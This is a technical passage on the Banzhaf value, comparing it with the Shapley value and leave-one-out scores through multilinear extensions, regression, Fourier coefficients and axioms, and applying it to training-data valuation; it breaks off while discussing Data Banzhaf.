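Adding a to the empty set raises accuracy by 0.20. Adding it to b alone raises accuracy by 0.02, to c alone by 0.20, and to b and c together by 0.04. The Banzhaf value of a is the average of these four changes, 0.46/4 = 0.115. The Shapley value weights them by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives about 0.1167. The leave-one-out score uses only the last change, 0.04, which is the difference in accuracy between the full training set and the set without a.

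| Photograph | Added to nothing | Added to one other | Added to both others | Banzhaf value | Shapley value | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.20 | 0.02 (to b), 0.20 (to c) | 0.04 | 0.115 | 0.1167 | 0.04 |
| b | 0.20 | 0.02 (to a), 0.20 (to c) | 0.04 | 0.115 | 0.1167 | 0.04 |
| c | −0.04 | −0.04 (to a), −0.04 (to b) | −0.02 | −0.035 | −0.0333 | −0.02 |
| Total | | | | 0.195 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

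All three methods give c a negative score. Their scores differ most for a and b, which have low leave-one-out scores because each can replace the other. Removing either one lowers accuracy by 0.04, but removing both would lower it from 0.70 to 0.46. The Banzhaf and Shapley values also count training sets that contain neither photograph, and adding one of them to such a set raises accuracy by 0.20.

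The Shapley values add up to 0.20, the whole gain from 0.50 to 0.70, as efficiency requires. The Banzhaf values add up to 0.005 less. We can trace this shortfall by splitting the payoff into dividends. A coalition's dividend is the part of its payoff that its smaller coalitions do not account for. Photographs a and b have dividends of 0.20 each, and c has −0.04. From these alone, a and b together would reach 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.90, but they reach only 0.72, so the pair's dividend is −0.18. The other two pairs have dividends of 0. Adding these dividends to the initial 0.50 gives an accuracy of 0.68 for the full set. Its actual accuracy is 0.70, so the three photographs together have a dividend of 0.02.

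Casajus, Kohl and Näther (2013) show in their University of Leipzig lecture slides, *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, that the Shapley value splits a coalition's dividend equally among its t members, while the Banzhaf value gives each member 1/2^(t−1) of it. The shares are the same for coalitions of one or two members. In a coalition of three, the Banzhaf value gives each member a quarter, so a quarter of the dividend goes to nobody. A quarter of 0.02 is the missing 0.005.

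The gap grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose ten partners earn $1,024 only if all of them take part. Each partner has a Banzhaf value of $2 and a Shapley value of $102.40, so the Banzhaf values add up to only $20. The total can also be too large. Majority voting among three players has a dividend of 1 for each pair and −2 for all three. Because the Banzhaf value distributes only part of the negative dividend, the values add up to 3/2 instead of 1.

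So the Banzhaf value is a poor way to divide money. Haimanko reports another interpretation, from the economist Alvin Roth, in which a value is each player's estimate of what being in the game is worth to them. Different players' estimates need not be consistent, so they need not add up to the amount available. Under this interpretation the Banzhaf value describes players with an "unduly pessimistic view of their bargaining abilities". That fits the ten partners, who each expect $2 from a pot of $1,024. It fits the three voters less well, since each expects half of the prize and together they expect more than all of it.

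### Players who join with a given probability

The Banzhaf and Shapley values both come from a single function, the multilinear extension, which Owen (1972) introduced. Suppose that each player j joins independently with probability x_j. The multilinear extension f is the expected payoff:

f(x) = the sum over all coalitions S of v(S) × [the product of x_j for every j in S] × [the product of (1 − x_j) for every j outside S]

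If every probability is 0 or 1, only one coalition can form, and f equals its payoff. These cases are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and f extends the payoffs to the rest of the cube.

The function is linear in each x_i, so its slope in that direction is the expected payoff when player i is certain to join minus the expected payoff when i is certain to stay out. This slope is i's expected marginal contribution, given the other players' probabilities, and it does not depend on x_i.

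At the centre of the cube, every probability is 1/2 and all 2^(n−1) coalitions of the other players are equally likely. The slope there is therefore the Banzhaf value, as Owen showed in 1975. Now give all the players the same probability t, and let t run from 0 to 1. This traces the diagonal of the cube, from the corner where nobody joins to the corner where everybody does. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the slope at each point of it:

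slope for i at t = the sum of t^s × (1 − t)^(n−1−s) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] over all coalitions S without i

where s is the number of players in S. The average of t^s × (1 − t)^(n−1−s) over all t from 0 to 1 is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, which is the weight that the Shapley value gives to a coalition of that size. The Shapley value is therefore the average slope along the diagonal.

For majority voting among three players, the extension is

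f = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃

and the first player's slope is x₂ + x₃ − 2x₂x₃. On the diagonal this is 2t(1 − t). At t = 1/2 it equals 1/2, the Banzhaf value. Its average from 0 to 1 is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, the Shapley value. The slope is highest at the centre and falls to 0 at both ends, where the other two voters agree and a third vote makes no difference, so the average is lower than the middle.

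The extension for the three photographs uses their dividends as coefficients:

f = 0.50 + 0.20x_a + 0.20x_b − 0.04x_c − 0.18x_a x_b + 0.02x_a x_b x_c

The slope for a is 0.20 − 0.18x_b + 0.02x_b x_c, and for c it is −0.04 + 0.02x_a x_b.

| Chance that each other photograph is in the set | Slope for a (and b) | Slope for c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | −0.040 |
| 1/4 | 0.156 | −0.039 |
| 1/2 | 0.115 | −0.035 |
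| 3/4 | 0.076 | −0.029 |
| 1 | 0.040 | −0.020 |

The first row gives each photograph's effect on an untrained model, and the last gives the leave-one-out scores. The Banzhaf value is the middle row, and the Shapley value is the average over the whole range. The leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley scores therefore differ only in how much other data is assumed to be present. This matters a lot for a and b, because each loses most of its worth as the other becomes likely to be present.

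*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) shows that the Banzhaf value is also the average slope over the whole cube, where each player's probability varies separately. The slope is linear in each of the other players' probabilities, so averaging over independent probabilities gives the same result as replacing each one with its mean. Any independent distributions with a mean of 1/2 therefore give the Banzhaf value. This extends Straffin's two models of voting to any numerical payoff, with a separate probability for each player producing the Banzhaf value and a shared one producing the Shapley value. Other ways of averaging along the diagonal give other members of the family called semivalues. *A note on values and multilinear extensions* (Roth, 1977) axiomatises a class of values related to the extension that includes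 both the Banzhaf and Shapley values.

### Two levels and very many players

The extension also explains the product rule in two-tier voting, under which a citizen's power is the chance of deciding the constituency vote times the representative's Banzhaf measure. The citizens' probabilities of voting yes determine each representative's probability of voting yes, and the representatives' probabilities determine the expected result in the council. By the chain rule, a citizen's slope is therefore the slope inside the constituency times the representative's slope in the council at the other representatives' probabilities. If those probabilities are all 1/2, the representative's slope in the council is the Banzhaf measure, so the product rule holds.

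In the earlier example, where the representatives of Y and Z each voted yes with probability 1/8, the slope for X's representative is 1/8 + 1/8 − 2/64 = 7/32, as before. The slope does not depend on the probability that X's own representative votes yes, so only the other constituencies need to be balanced.

According to Haimanko, Owen stated a property of this kind in 1978 for groups whose internal games are constant-sum. For simple games, Randolph and colleagues called this condition balance and believed it was new.

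The slope can also be used to define the value for infinitely many players, each too small to make any difference alone. But Haimanko points out that the Banzhaf value needs the slope at one exact point, the middle of the diagonal, where it may not exist. The Shapley value avoids this difficulty because it averages the slopes along the diagonal, and Robert Aumann and Shapley proved in 1974 that, for a broad class of such games, the slopes exist at almost every point. Haimanko therefore restricts the definition of the Banzhaf value to a class of smoother games. In a finite game the slope always exists, but the Banzhaf value still depends on a single point. If the payoff changes sharply when about half the players have joined, the Banzhaf value reflects almost only that change, while the Shapley value averages over coalitions of every size.

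### The slope of the best linear fit

The Banzhaf value is also a regression coefficient. Suppose we want to predict the payoff of every coalition by giving each player a fixed score:

g(S) = c₀ + the sum of c_i over all members i of S

In *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (1992), Hammer and Holzman studied how to choose the scores that minimize the sum of squared differences between g and v over all 2^n coalitions. Marichal and Mathonet explain that the best score for each player is their Banzhaf value.

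The proof uses the fact that exactly half of the coalitions that contain a also contain b, and the same is true of the coalitions that don't contain a. Membership of one player is therefore uncorrelated with membership of any other. This makes the coefficients easier to interpret than in an ordinary regression, where the explanatory variables are usually correlated. The best coefficient for a is the average payoff of the coalitions with a minus the average payoff of those without, which is 0.695 − 0.58 = 0.115 for the photographs. This difference equals a's average marginal contribution, because each coalition without a can be paired with the one formed when a joins.

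With c₀ = 0.54, the best fit for the photographs is as follows.

| Training set | Actual accuracy | Linear fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.540 | −0.040 |
| a (or b) | 0.70 | 0.655 | +0.045 |
| c | 0.46 | 0.505 | −0.045 |
| a, b | 0.72 | 0.770 | −0.050 |
| a, c (or b, c) | 0.66 | 0.620 | +0.040 |
| a, b, c | 0.70 | 0.735 | −0.035 |

The fit accounts for 79 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Its prediction for a and b together is too high because they are near duplicates, and a fixed score for each cannot reflect that overlap. For the parity game, the best fit is a flat line at 1/2, which explains none of the variation. How well the line fits is therefore a useful check on how much the values leave out.

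To describe what they leave out, researchers use the Banzhaf interaction index. For a pair of players i and j it is the average of

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

over all coalitions S of the others. It is negative when the two overlap and positive when they work better together. For a and b it is −0.17, and for a and c it is 0.01. Marichal and Mathonet note that it is the coefficient of the product x_i x_j in the best fit that also allows for pairs. Averaging can hide interactions too. In majority voting among three, two voters need each other if the third votes no and can replace each other if the third votes yes. These cases give +1 and −1, so the interaction index is 0.

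The Shapley value solves a different least-squares problem. According to Marichal and Mathonet, Abraham Charnes and colleagues obtained it in 1988 by requiring the scores to add up to the full gain and by giving coalitions particular unequal weights. The Banzhaf fit doesn't require its scores to add up to the full gain, and for the photographs they add up to 0.195.

Marichal and Mathonet weight each coalition by the probability that it would form if the players joined independently with given probabilities. The scores that give the best linear fit are then the slopes of the multilinear extension at those probabilities. The two constructions therefore agree everywhere inside the cube, and the Banzhaf value is their common result at the centre.

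They also propose a scaled version of the index that can be compared between games. For a single player, it is the correlation between the player's membership and the payoff, which equals half the Banzhaf value divided by the standard deviation of v over all coalitions. For the photographs, it is about 0.61 for a and b and −0.19 for c. It lies between −1 and 1, and unlike division by the total, it is undefined only if every coalition has the same payoff.

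### The Fourier coefficient

Computer scientists often analyse functions of yes-or-no inputs by breaking them into simpler pieces, much as engineers break a sound into pure tones. Code each player as +1 if in the coalition and −1 if out of it. Then any characteristic function is a sum of products of these codes, each with its own coefficient, and there is only one way to write it like this. For the photographs, where a, b and c now stand for +1 or −1,

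U = 0.6375 + 0.0575a + 0.0575b − 0.0175c − 0.0425ab + 0.0025ac + 0.0025bc + 0.0025abc

The numbers in front are Fourier coefficients, and those of a, b and c alone are the first-order ones. A player's Banzhaf value is twice its first-order coefficient, because going from out to in moves the code from −1 to +1, a change of 2. Marichal and Mathonet give the general version, in which the Banzhaf interaction index of a group of k players is 2^k times the coefficient of the product of their variables.

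The sign relating the Banzhaf value to the first-order Fourier coefficient depends on how a player's presence is coded. Katar (2026), in *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions*, follows the common convention of coding a present player as −1, which makes the Banzhaf value −2 times the coefficient. It helps to check which convention a software library uses, because assuming the wrong one makes the most helpful players appear the most harmful.

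The squares of all the coefficients except the constant add up to the variance of v over all coalitions. For the photographs, the first-order terms contribute 79.1 per cent of the variance. The linear fit misses the other 20.9 per cent, with 20.7 points coming from the product ab and 0.2 from all other terms.

For votes, it is natural to code the result as well, with +1 for a proposal that passes and −1 for one that fails. This doubles the scale of the payoff, so each voter's first-order coefficient equals their Banzhaf measure. For majority voting among three voters, the formula is (a + b + c − abc)/2, with a coefficient of 1/2 for each voter. The coefficient is the average product of the voter's code and the result's code, which equals the voter's chance of being on the winning side minus their chance of being on the losing side. Penrose defined power as this difference in 1952.

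*Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (2020) uses the name Chow parameters for the same numbers. The name comes from the study of electronic circuits that add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Such a circuit is equivalent to a weighted voting game, with inputs in place of voters. Dubey and Shapley noted in 1979 that theories equivalent to Banzhaf's existed in fields from sociology to electrical engineering.

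In this notation, the parity game with three players is 1/2 + abc/2. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) uses parity functions as the building blocks of the Fourier transform. They are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to 0 over all coalitions. The lamp's behaviour varies only through the three-way term abc, which is therefore uncorrelated with a, b and c separately. Each switch's Banzhaf value is 0 because it averages signed effects, with equal weight on every setting of the other switches, so the gains and losses cancel.

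## Which axioms single out the Banzhaf value?

The Banzhaf and Shapley values both average marginal contributions, and the formulas alone give no reason to prefer one set of weights to the other. Game theorists therefore also write down properties that a good measure should have, called axioms, and look for a list that only one measure satisfies. Anyone who rejects that measure must then reject at least one axiom on the list, and anyone choosing between two measures can look for an axiom that one satisfies and the other doesn't.

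### Four conditions for voting rules

According to Napel, Dubey and Shapley proved in 1979 that the Banzhaf measure is the only index for simple games that meets four conditions:

- Anonymity: a voter's power depends on the voter's role under the rule, not on the voter's name.
- The null player property: a voter with no swings has no power.
- The transfer property: a voter's power under rule v plus the same voter's power under rule w equals the voter's power under "v or w" plus the voter's power under "v and w".
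- The total: the voters' powers add up to the total number of swings divided by 2^(n−1).

Under "v or w", a coalition wins if it wins under at least one of the two rules, and under "v and w", it has to win under both. Suppose one rule requires A and B to agree, the other requires A and C to agree, and the third voter is a null player in each case. Then the "or" rule requires A and at least one of B and C to agree, and the "and" rule requires all three. A's measure is 1/2 under each original rule, 3/4 under "or" and 1/4 under "and", so both pairs add up to 1. B's measures are 1/2 and 0 under the original rules and 1/4 under each combined rule, so both pairs add up to 1/2. The sums always match because a coalition that wins under both original rules also wins under both combined ones, and a coalition that wins under just one original rule wins only under "or".

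*Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe 2026) gives an equivalent version of the transfer property that is easier to interpret. If the same coalitions change from losing to winning under two different rules, each voter's power must change by the same amount under both. Take the council of five, [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], and suppose the coalition AB becomes losing while every other coalition keeps its status. A and B lose one swing each, so their measures fall by 1/16. C, D and E gain one swing each, because any of them can now turn AB into a winning coalition. The transfer property requires the same changes under any other five-voter rule when only AB changes from winning to losing.

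The proof that only one index meets all four conditions starts with unanimity games, in which a coalition wins if it contains every member of some group T. Voters outside T are null players and have no power. The t members of T have the same role, so anonymity gives them equal power. Each member has a swing when all the others in T have joined, whatever the n − t outsiders do, so each has 2^(n−t) swings. The total condition then gives each member 2^(n−t)/2^(n−1), or 1/2^(t−1).

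Every simple game is an "or" combination of unanimity games, one for each minimal winning coalition. The "and" combination of two unanimity games is another unanimity game, whose group contains the members of both. Applying the transfer property repeatedly therefore gives the power in any simple game. For majority voting among three,

power under majority rule = power in AB + power in AC + power in BC − 2 × power in ABC

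where AB stands for the unanimity game of A and B, and so on. For A this is 1/2 + 1/2 + 0 − 2/4 = 1/2, the Banzhaf measure.

Replacing the total condition with efficiency, which requires the voters' powers to add up to 1, gives the Shapley–Shubik index. Each member of T then has power 1/t, and A's power under majority rule is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3. Dubey had proved this version in 1975. The two indices therefore share three conditions and differ only in the one that sets total power.

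Abe found that the proof for the Shapley–Shubik index needs the transfer property only for rules without a veto player, if the index also gives each voter the same power whether one counts the coalitions that can pass a proposal or those that can block it. The proof uses efficiency only to determine the index for unanimity games, so the weaker transfer requirement also works for the Banzhaf measure, which treats passing and blocking alike too.

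### Can everyone gain power at once?

Dubey and Shapley's fourth condition is the weak point of their list. Napel calls it "admittedly artificial", and it nearly assumes the answer, since it refers to the swings that the Banzhaf measure counts. Later researchers looked for conditions that someone might accept without already having the formula in mind.

*Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices revisited* (2001), which covers voting rules under which two separate groups can never both win, characterises the two indices with lists that differ in a single axiom. Haimanko (2025) describes the Shapley–Shubik version of that axiom in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*. When a minimal winning coalition becomes a losing one, the total power that its members lose must equal the total that the other voters gain. If AB becomes a losing coalition in the council of five, A and B each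 lose 1/20 on the Shapley–Shubik index, and C, D and E each gain 1/30, so both totals are 1/10. On the Banzhaf measure, A and B each lose 1/16, and C, D and E each gain 1/16, so total power rises by 1/16.

A weaker axiom than the requirement that power sum to 1 is enough to exclude the Banzhaf measure. Ezra Einy and Haimanko proved in 2011 that the Shapley–Shubik index is the only one that satisfies the transfer property, two standard conditions and a "gain-loss" requirement that nobody's power can rise unless somebody else's falls. The Banzhaf measure violates this requirement when three voters switch from unanimity to majority rule, because all three gain power. So the disagreement is less about whether power must sum to 1 than about whether voters can gain power only at one another's expense.

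Other characterisations use two-tier voting. *Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* derives the index from the transfer property, the product rule for citizens' power, and the requirement that no voter has negative power and at least one has positive power. *Composition independence in compound games* replaces the product rule with a weaker axiom, that a citizen's power does not depend on the voting rules in other constituencies, and adds more standard axioms to compensate. The Banzhaf measure satisfies the product rule and the independence axiom only if the other constituencies are balanced, so neither axiom can reasonably apply to every two-tier system.

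### Dropping efficiency for general payoffs

Shapley had characterised his value for general payoffs in 1953. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, asked which other values become possible without the efficiency axiom. They wanted measures of a player's prospects in a given role, and thought efficiency a natural requirement only for fair division. Four axioms remain:

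- Linearity: the value of a sum of two games is the sum of their values, and doubling the payoffs doubles the values.
- Symmetry: names do not matter.
- Monotonicity: if adding members never lowers the payoff, no player has a negative value.
- Projection: if every player adds a fixed amount whatever the others do, that amount is the player's value.

Linearity is convenient for valuing training data. A model's accuracy is its average score over the test examples, so a training example's value is the average of its values for the individual test examples.

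A value that satisfies all four axioms is called a semivalue. Dubey and colleagues proved that every semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions, with nonnegative weights that depend only on the size of the coalition and sum to 1 over all coalitions. Conversely, any such weights give a semivalue for a fixed set of players.

They found that if a semivalue's weights also stay consistent when the number of players changes, it averages a player's slope along the diagonal of the multilinear extension, using some probability distribution for t, the chance that each of the other players has joined. Different distributions give different semivalues. The Banzhaf value puts all the probability on t = 1/2, the leave-one-out score puts it all on t = 1, and the Shapley value gives every t equal weight.

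The table gives the weight of each coalition that a player could join, for five players and in general.

| Size of coalition | Number of coalitions | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1/20 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 1/30 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1/20 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/16 |
| s, with n players | (n−1)! / (s!(n−1−s)!) | 1 if s = n−1, otherwise 0 | s!(n−s−1)! / n! | 1/2^(n−1) |

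Of all the semivalues, only the Shapley value is efficient.

### When two players merge

Efficiency picks out the Shapley value. *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (Lehrer, 1988) instead uses an axiom about mergers to pick out the Banzhaf value. Suppose that players i and j merge into a single player, so that a coalition contains both of them or neither. The axiom, 2-efficiency, requires the merged player's value to equal the sum of the two separate values.

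To see that the Banzhaf value passes, take any coalition S without i and j. Player i can join S or S with j, and player j can join S or S with i. Write S+i for S with i added. The four marginal contributions are

[v(S+i) − v(S)] + [v(S+i+j) − v(S+j)] + [v(S+j) − v(S)] + [v(S+i+j) − v(S+i)] = 2 × [v(S+i+j) − v(S)]

because v(S+i) and v(S+j) cancel. The Banzhaf value gives all four the weight 1/2^(n−1). Adding over every S, the two values come to 2/2^(n−1), or 1/2^(n−2), times the sum of v(S+i+j) − v(S). This is the merged player's Banzhaf value in a game of n − 1 players.

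The cancellation needs equal weights. If the other players are each present with probability t, the same algebra gives

value of i + value of j − value of the merged player = (2t − 1) × interaction of i and j

where the interaction is the expected value of v(S+i+j) − v(S+i) − v(S+j) + v(S). At t = 1/2 the right-hand side is 0 whatever the payoffs are.

Averaging over several values of t cannot satisfy 2-efficiency in every game. With a third player k, the difference must vanish both for an interaction that appears only when k is absent and for one that appears only when k is present. So (2t − 1)(1 − t) and (2t − 1)t must both average 0. Subtracting the first from the second gives (2t − 1)², which must also average 0. Since a square is never negative, this happens only if t is always 1/2. The Banzhaf value is therefore the only semivalue that satisfies 2-efficiency.

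The near-identical photographs a and b from the data set of three are an example. Their Banzhaf values add up to 0.23. Merged into one item, they add 0.22 to the empty set and 0.24 to c, so the merged item's Banzhaf value is the average, also 0.23. Their leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.08, while the merged item's score is 0.24.

In the council of five, A and B have Banzhaf measures of 11/16 and 5/16, which add up to 1. If they merge, they have 55 votes and can pass anything alone, so the merged voter is a dictator with a measure of 1. Their Shapley–Shubik indices add up to 13/20 before the merger, and the merged voter's index is 1. The extra 7/20 comes from C, D and E, who had 7/60 each and now have nothing.

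2-efficiency also explains why France and Germany's combined normalised index would fall if they formed a bloc in the Council of the EU. The bloc's unnormalised measure would equal the sum of their separate measures, so the index would fall only because the total used to normalise it would rise.

The guarantee applies only to mergers of two players. C, D and E have measures of 3/16 each, or 9/16 together. If all three merge, they have 45 votes to A's 35 and B's 20, any two of the three remaining voters can pass a proposal, and the bloc's measure is 1/2. The total falls by 1/16 because merging D and E reduces C's measure from 3/16 to 1/8. D and E together have 6/16, as 2-efficiency requires, and when C joins them the bloc has 6/16 + 2/16 = 1/2. A merger of three can also raise the total, since three voters who must be unanimous have measures of 1/4 each, or 3/4 together, and a measure of 1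 as a single voter.

### Two axioms are enough

Lehrer's main theorems combine a merger axiom with linearity or, for simple games, the transfer property. Nowak's 1997 paper, *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom*, uses neither linearity nor the transfer property. It builds on H. P. Young's 1985 characterisation of the Shapley value by efficiency, symmetry and marginality. Marginality means that a player's value depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. Nowak replaced efficiency with 2-efficiency and added the dummy player axiom, under which a player who adds the same amount to every coalition receives that amount. The Banzhaf value is the only value on the set of all games that satisfies these four axioms.

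Nowak also showed that 2-efficiency cannot be weakened here to the requirement that merging never lowers two players' combined value. Assigning each player the smallest of their marginal contributions satisfies this requirement and all the other axioms, but it is not the Banzhaf value.

Two of Nowak's four axioms are unnecessary. *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus, 2010) proves that the dummy player axiom and 2-efficiency are enough to single out the Banzhaf value. This corrected Casajus's earlier claim that none of the axioms in a similar list was redundant.

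2-efficiency already implies symmetry. If we add an idle player k to a game and merge k with i, the merged player has i's old role, and we can call it either i or k. In both cases its value is the sum of the values i and k had before the merger, so the player's value doesn't depend on its name.

Suppose two partners, P and Q, earn $10 and $4 alone and $20 together. Their values can be found from a second game with a third player, R, who adds $6 to any coalition. In this game P and Q each earn $4 alone and $14 together, so merging P with R gives back the original game. Merging P with Q instead leaves two players who each add a fixed amount, $14 and $6, so the dummy player axiom gives P and Q $14 between them and R $6. P and Q have the same role, so each gets $7. P's value in the original game is therefore $7 + $6 = $13. Merging the original partners leaves one player who earns $20, so Q's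 value is the remaining $7, and both values equal the Banzhaf values.

Merging pairs of players extends the value from two-player games to larger ones. In majority voting among three, merging any two voters produces a dictator with a value of 1, so each pair of values adds up to 1 and each voter's value must be 1/2. In a larger game, the values of any three players follow in the same way from the three games formed by merging two of them. Lehrer had already noted that 2-efficiency extends the usual values for two players to all games in only one way.

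Both axioms are necessary. The Shapley value satisfies the dummy player axiom but not 2-efficiency. A rule that gives every player v(N)/2^(n−1) satisfies 2-efficiency but not the dummy player axiom.

Casajus's theorem also holds for the class of superadditive games, in which two separate groups never do worse by joining. It fails for the class of all games with payoffs of 0 and 1, which includes games where adding a member turns a win into a loss. Suppose P wins alone but P and Q together lose. P's Banzhaf value is 1/2. But a rule that gives the Banzhaf value when the full coalition wins, and 0 to everyone when it loses, gives P 0 and still meets both axioms. The theorem does hold for simple games as defined here, which exclude this game. With two voters there are only four simple games. Two are dictatorships, where the dummy player axiom determines the values. The other two treat the voters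 alike, and each voter must have 1/2.

### Players who cannot merge

Axioms about mergers compare games with different numbers of players. Béal and colleagues instead characterise the Banzhaf value for a fixed set of players, using the dummy player axiom and "strong transfer invariance". The second axiom requires that player i's value stay the same when payoff shifts from one coalition containing i to another. The Banzhaf value satisfies this because it weights all of i's coalitions equally, whereas the Shapley value can violate it because its weights can differ between coalitions.

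Their argument also applies to the photographs, where a's four marginal contributions average 0.115. We can shift accuracy between the four training sets that contain a until a always adds exactly 0.115. Under the axiom, these shifts don't change a's value. Photograph a is now a dummy player, so its value must be 0.115. The axiom is plausible if a player cares about the total gained over all coalitions and has no reason to care about the size of each coalition. Anyone who thinks that a contribution to a small data set should count differently from a contribution to a large one will reject it.

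*Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus and Takeng, 2024) starts from the effects players have on one another. The second-order payoff of b with respect to a is a's value with b in the game minus a's value without b. The Banzhaf value of a is 0.115 with photograph b in the game and would be 0.20 without it, so the second-order payoff is −0.085, half the interaction index of the pair.

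They then adapt the earlier axioms to these effects. Second-order 2-efficiency requires a merged pair's effect on a third player to equal the sum of the two separate effects. Photographs a and b each raise c's Banzhaf value by 0.005, and merged into one item they raise it by 0.01. Each raises c's Shapley value by about 0.0067, but merged they raise it by only 0.01. The second-order dummy player axiom requires that if i changes j's marginal contribution by the same amount whichever other players join, i changes j's value by half that amount.

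These two axioms characterise the Banzhaf value when combined with the requirement that a lone player's value is whatever that player earns. This requirement rules out adding 1 to everybody's value, which would leave all the effects unchanged. The second-order dummy axiom and ordinary 2-efficiency also characterise the Banzhaf value, without the lone-player requirement. These theorems describe the value in a new way, but they add little to the case for it because they still assume that mergers are neutral.

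| Theorem | Axioms | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Dubey and Shapley | Anonymity, null player, transfer, total number of swings | Simple games |
| Lehrer | 2-efficiency, usual values for two players | All games, superadditive games, all games with payoffs of 0 and 1 |
| Nowak | 2-efficiency, symmetry, dummy player, marginality | All games, superadditive games, all games with payoffs of 0 and 1 |
| Casajus | 2-efficiency, dummy player | All games, superadditive games, simple games |
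| Béal and colleagues | Strong transfer invariance, dummy player | All games with a fixed set of players |
| Casajus and Takeng | 2-efficiency, second-order dummy player | All games, superadditive games, all games with payoffs of 0 and 1 |

The extension of Nowak's theorem to the narrower classes comes from *Marginality, differential marginality, and the Banzhaf value* (2011).

### What does it cost to give up efficiency?

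No value can satisfy efficiency, 2-efficiency and the dummy player axiom together. Suppose three people share $100 if at least two of them agree. If any two merge, they can take the $100 alone, so the dummy player axiom gives the merged pair $100 and the third person nothing. By 2-efficiency, the values of any two people before merging must also add up to $100, so each person's value is $50. The three values then add up to $150, but efficiency requires them to add up to $100.

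This is a serious defect for dividing money, because the values can add up to far less or far more than the amount available. The ten partners' values came to $20 out of $1,024. In a simple majority vote among 10,001 people, the Banzhaf measures add up to about 80, although the prize to share is only 1, and the total grows without limit as more voters join. Dubey and colleagues proved that semivalues avoid this kind of growth only if they spread t smoothly enough between 0 and 1, and the Banzhaf value puts all its weight on t = 1/2.

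Rescaling the values so that they add up to the right amount gives up the properties that characterise the Banzhaf value. Napel notes that the normalised index loses the transfer property. It also loses 2-efficiency, since A and B together have 16/25 of the normalised power in the council of five but all of it after merging. Sharing the shortfall equally does not work either, because an idle eleventh person who joined the ten partners would receive $91.27.

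The Shapley value avoids all this, but people can then change their combined payment by merging or splitting, as A and B could. That matters if someone selling data can open two accounts. The Banzhaf value prevents this only when one account splits into two or two merge into one, since the total can change with three. When a fixed sum of money is divided among players whose identities are known, efficiency seems clearly more important than neutrality to mergers.

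For voting, the answer depends on what power means. Haimanko reports the objection that efficiency makes the Shapley–Shubik index an already normalised measure, which casts doubt on using it to compare a voter's influence under different rules. Haimanko replies by deriving the index without assuming efficiency. For rules without a veto player, a voter's Shapley–Shubik index equals the average of the indices the voter would have if each voter in turn dropped out. Under majority rule among three voters, A's index is 0 if A drops out and 1/2 if either of the others does, since the remaining two must then agree. The average is 1/3, which is A's index under the full rule. The Banzhaf measure gives the same three numbers, and so the same average, but A's measure under the full rule is 1/2.

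Haimanko considers it reasonable to expect this kind of consistency from a measure of influence. If it is, the argument for the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence need not rely on the idea of dividing a prize. But the average includes the case in which A is absent and has no power, and it is hard to see why a voter's influence when present should reflect that.

When only a ranking is needed, as when someone wants to discard the least useful training examples, it doesn't matter that the Banzhaf value fails efficiency. Multiplying all the values by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so it makes no difference whether they add up to 0.195 or 0.20. Efficiency doesn't make a ranking any better either, since an equal split of the total is efficient but doesn't rank anyone. The Banzhaf and Shapley values can still rank players differently, as in Straffin's game with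 eight voters, but efficiency is not the cause.

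## Why use the Banzhaf value to score training data?

Data valuation treats training a machine-learning model as a game, as in the example of the three photographs. The players are the n training points, and the utility U(S) is the performance of a model trained on the subset S, usually its accuracy on held-out test examples. Each point's score is its value in this game.

A low score can flag an example with a wrong label, and high scores can guide a buyer. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model owner who can afford to buy or store only some of the available data. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) mentions another use, paying the people who supplied the data. Payments depend on the size of the scores, while cleaning and selection usually depend only on their order, so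 the Banzhaf value's lack of efficiency matters mainly for payment.

### Data Shapley and Beta Shapley

Two 2019 papers, one by Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou and the other by Ruoxi Jia and colleagues, proposed scoring training data with the Shapley value, which gives equal weight to every training set size. This method is known as Data Shapley.

In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou (2021) argued against weighting all training-set sizes equally. One more example hardly changes a model that has already learned from thousands. When U is based on the model's log-likelihood, a common measure of fit, the effect of adding a point shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/s², where s is the number of points already in the training set. Kwon and Zou also mislabelled one in ten points in sets of 200 training points. In small training sets, adding a correctly labelled point helped much more than adding a mislabelled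 one. In training sets of more than 150 points, they could no longer reliably tell the two groups apart on any of their four datasets.

Beta Shapley gives more weight to the training-set sizes that carry more information. It weights t, the chance that each other point is present, by a curve that can be flat, sloping or bell-shaped, depending on two parameters. The flat curve weights every t equally and gives Data Shapley. Some other settings give more weight to small training sets, while those that give more weight to large ones come close to the leave-one-out score.

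### Training the same model twice

Wang and Jia (2022) raised a different problem in *Data Banzhaf*. Kwon and Zou had used methods such as logistic regression, which give the same model every time. A neural network starts from random weights and processes its examples in a random order, so training twice on the same data gives two models with different accuracies. U(S) is therefore random. We can define it as the average accuracy over many runs, but measuring that average means training many models on every subset.

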